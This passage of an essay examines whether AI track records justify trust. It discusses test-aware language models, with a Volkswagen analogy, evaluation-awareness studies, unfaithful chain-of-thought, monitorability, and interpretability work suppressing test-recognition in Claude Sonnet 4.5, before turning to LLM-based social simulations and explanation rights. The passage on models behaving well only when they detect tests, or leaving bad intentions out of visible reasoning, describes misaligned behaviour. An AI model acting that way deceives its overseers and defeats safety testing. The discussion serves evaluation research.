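Large language models have long records of good and bad behaviour, both in tests and in use. But a record from tests is weaker evidence if a model can tell a test from real use. Car emissions tests have had the same problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

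A language model could learn similar behaviour without anybody intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that often resemble tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation in ten, except when it detects that it is being tested, and it detects 95 per cent of tests. A hundred tests would then reveal an average of 0.5 failures, instead of the 10 they would reveal if it detected none.

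In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked several models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people scored 92 per cent. Models could therefore often recognise a test when asked to, but this doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

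Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it is being tested or that it plans to cheat, a monitor may notice. But in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time.

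Researchers from several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's visible reasoning is useful for safety but fragile. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and behave just as badly. So the absence of suspicious reasoning is some evidence of safety, but not enough on its own.

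Evidence from inside a model can help people judge whether to trust it. In its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported looking for internal representations linked to recognising a test. When researchers suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Even allowing for this effect, Anthropic judged that the model behaved better than its predecessors.

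The experiment didn't explain how the model decides what to do, and suppressing a representation may have side effects, as lesions do. But it corrected the model's track record, which more tests of the same kind could not have done. This suggests that reliabilists have their own reason to look inside a model, because even a partial explanation can show whether its track record is good evidence of its reliability.

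### Societies of language models

Some researchers now simulate societies using language models as the people. Each agent gets a description of a person and a situation, and the agents then talk, trade, vote or spread rumours. Both the agents and the society they form are hard to understand. In Schelling's model, anyone can state the rule each agent follows, so people can learn something from the segregation that results. If the agents are language models, researchers may not know why any one of them moved, so producing a pattern in the simulation explains much less.

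Still, these agents can respond to situations that no programmer foresaw, and researchers don't have to reduce complex behaviour to a simple rule. The agents can also predict individuals' answers fairly accurately. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The resulting agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

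That validation is useful for predicting surveys, but it doesn't test what happens when agents influence one another. Small errors in each agent could add up to a large error in the society. For example, if every agent were slightly too agreeable, a simulated town might reach a consensus that no real town would.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews studies that use language models as simulated agents. It found that most studies judged their simulations mainly by whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. Even the more careful studies often failed to show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. Believability is a particularly weak test here because developers train language models to produce plausible text.

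Matching a known social pattern is weaker evidence for a simulation whose agents run on a language model than for an ordinary simulation. The model's training text probably covers segregation, bank runs and the results of famous experiments. If the agents reproduce one of these, they may be repeating that text rather than showing how such patterns arise. A better test would be whether the simulation can reproduce an event that happened after the model's training ended. Researchers could also give the same task to several models, although models trained on much the same text are far from independent.

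### When is reliability enough?

For most uses, a good record is probably enough reason to trust a model that nobody understands. If people can check the output, errors do little harm and conditions don't change much, there is little reason to demand an explanation. Insisting on one can also do harm. If a careful trial showed that an opaque program found more tumours than doctors did, with no more false alarms, refusing to use it could lead to deaths. Explanations can also be wrong, as Starbuck's was when he explained results produced by two missing minus signs.

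Knowing why a system works matters most when its errors are rare, serious or hard to notice. Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which was not true for Ariane 5. For an event that has never happened, such as a new kind of financial crisis, there may be no relevant record to test against.

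People may also have a right to an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder point out that a biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone seriously. They contrast this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The company that sells COMPAS keeps its workings secret. A defendant who learns only that the program is usually right can't find out whether it used their race or a mistake in their file, so they have nothing specific to challenge.

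Neither a defendant nor a doctor needs to understand the whole program. Just seeing which facts the program used would help a defendant a great deal. A doctor choosing between the two hospitals' networks mainly needs to know whether either depends on the scanner's mark.
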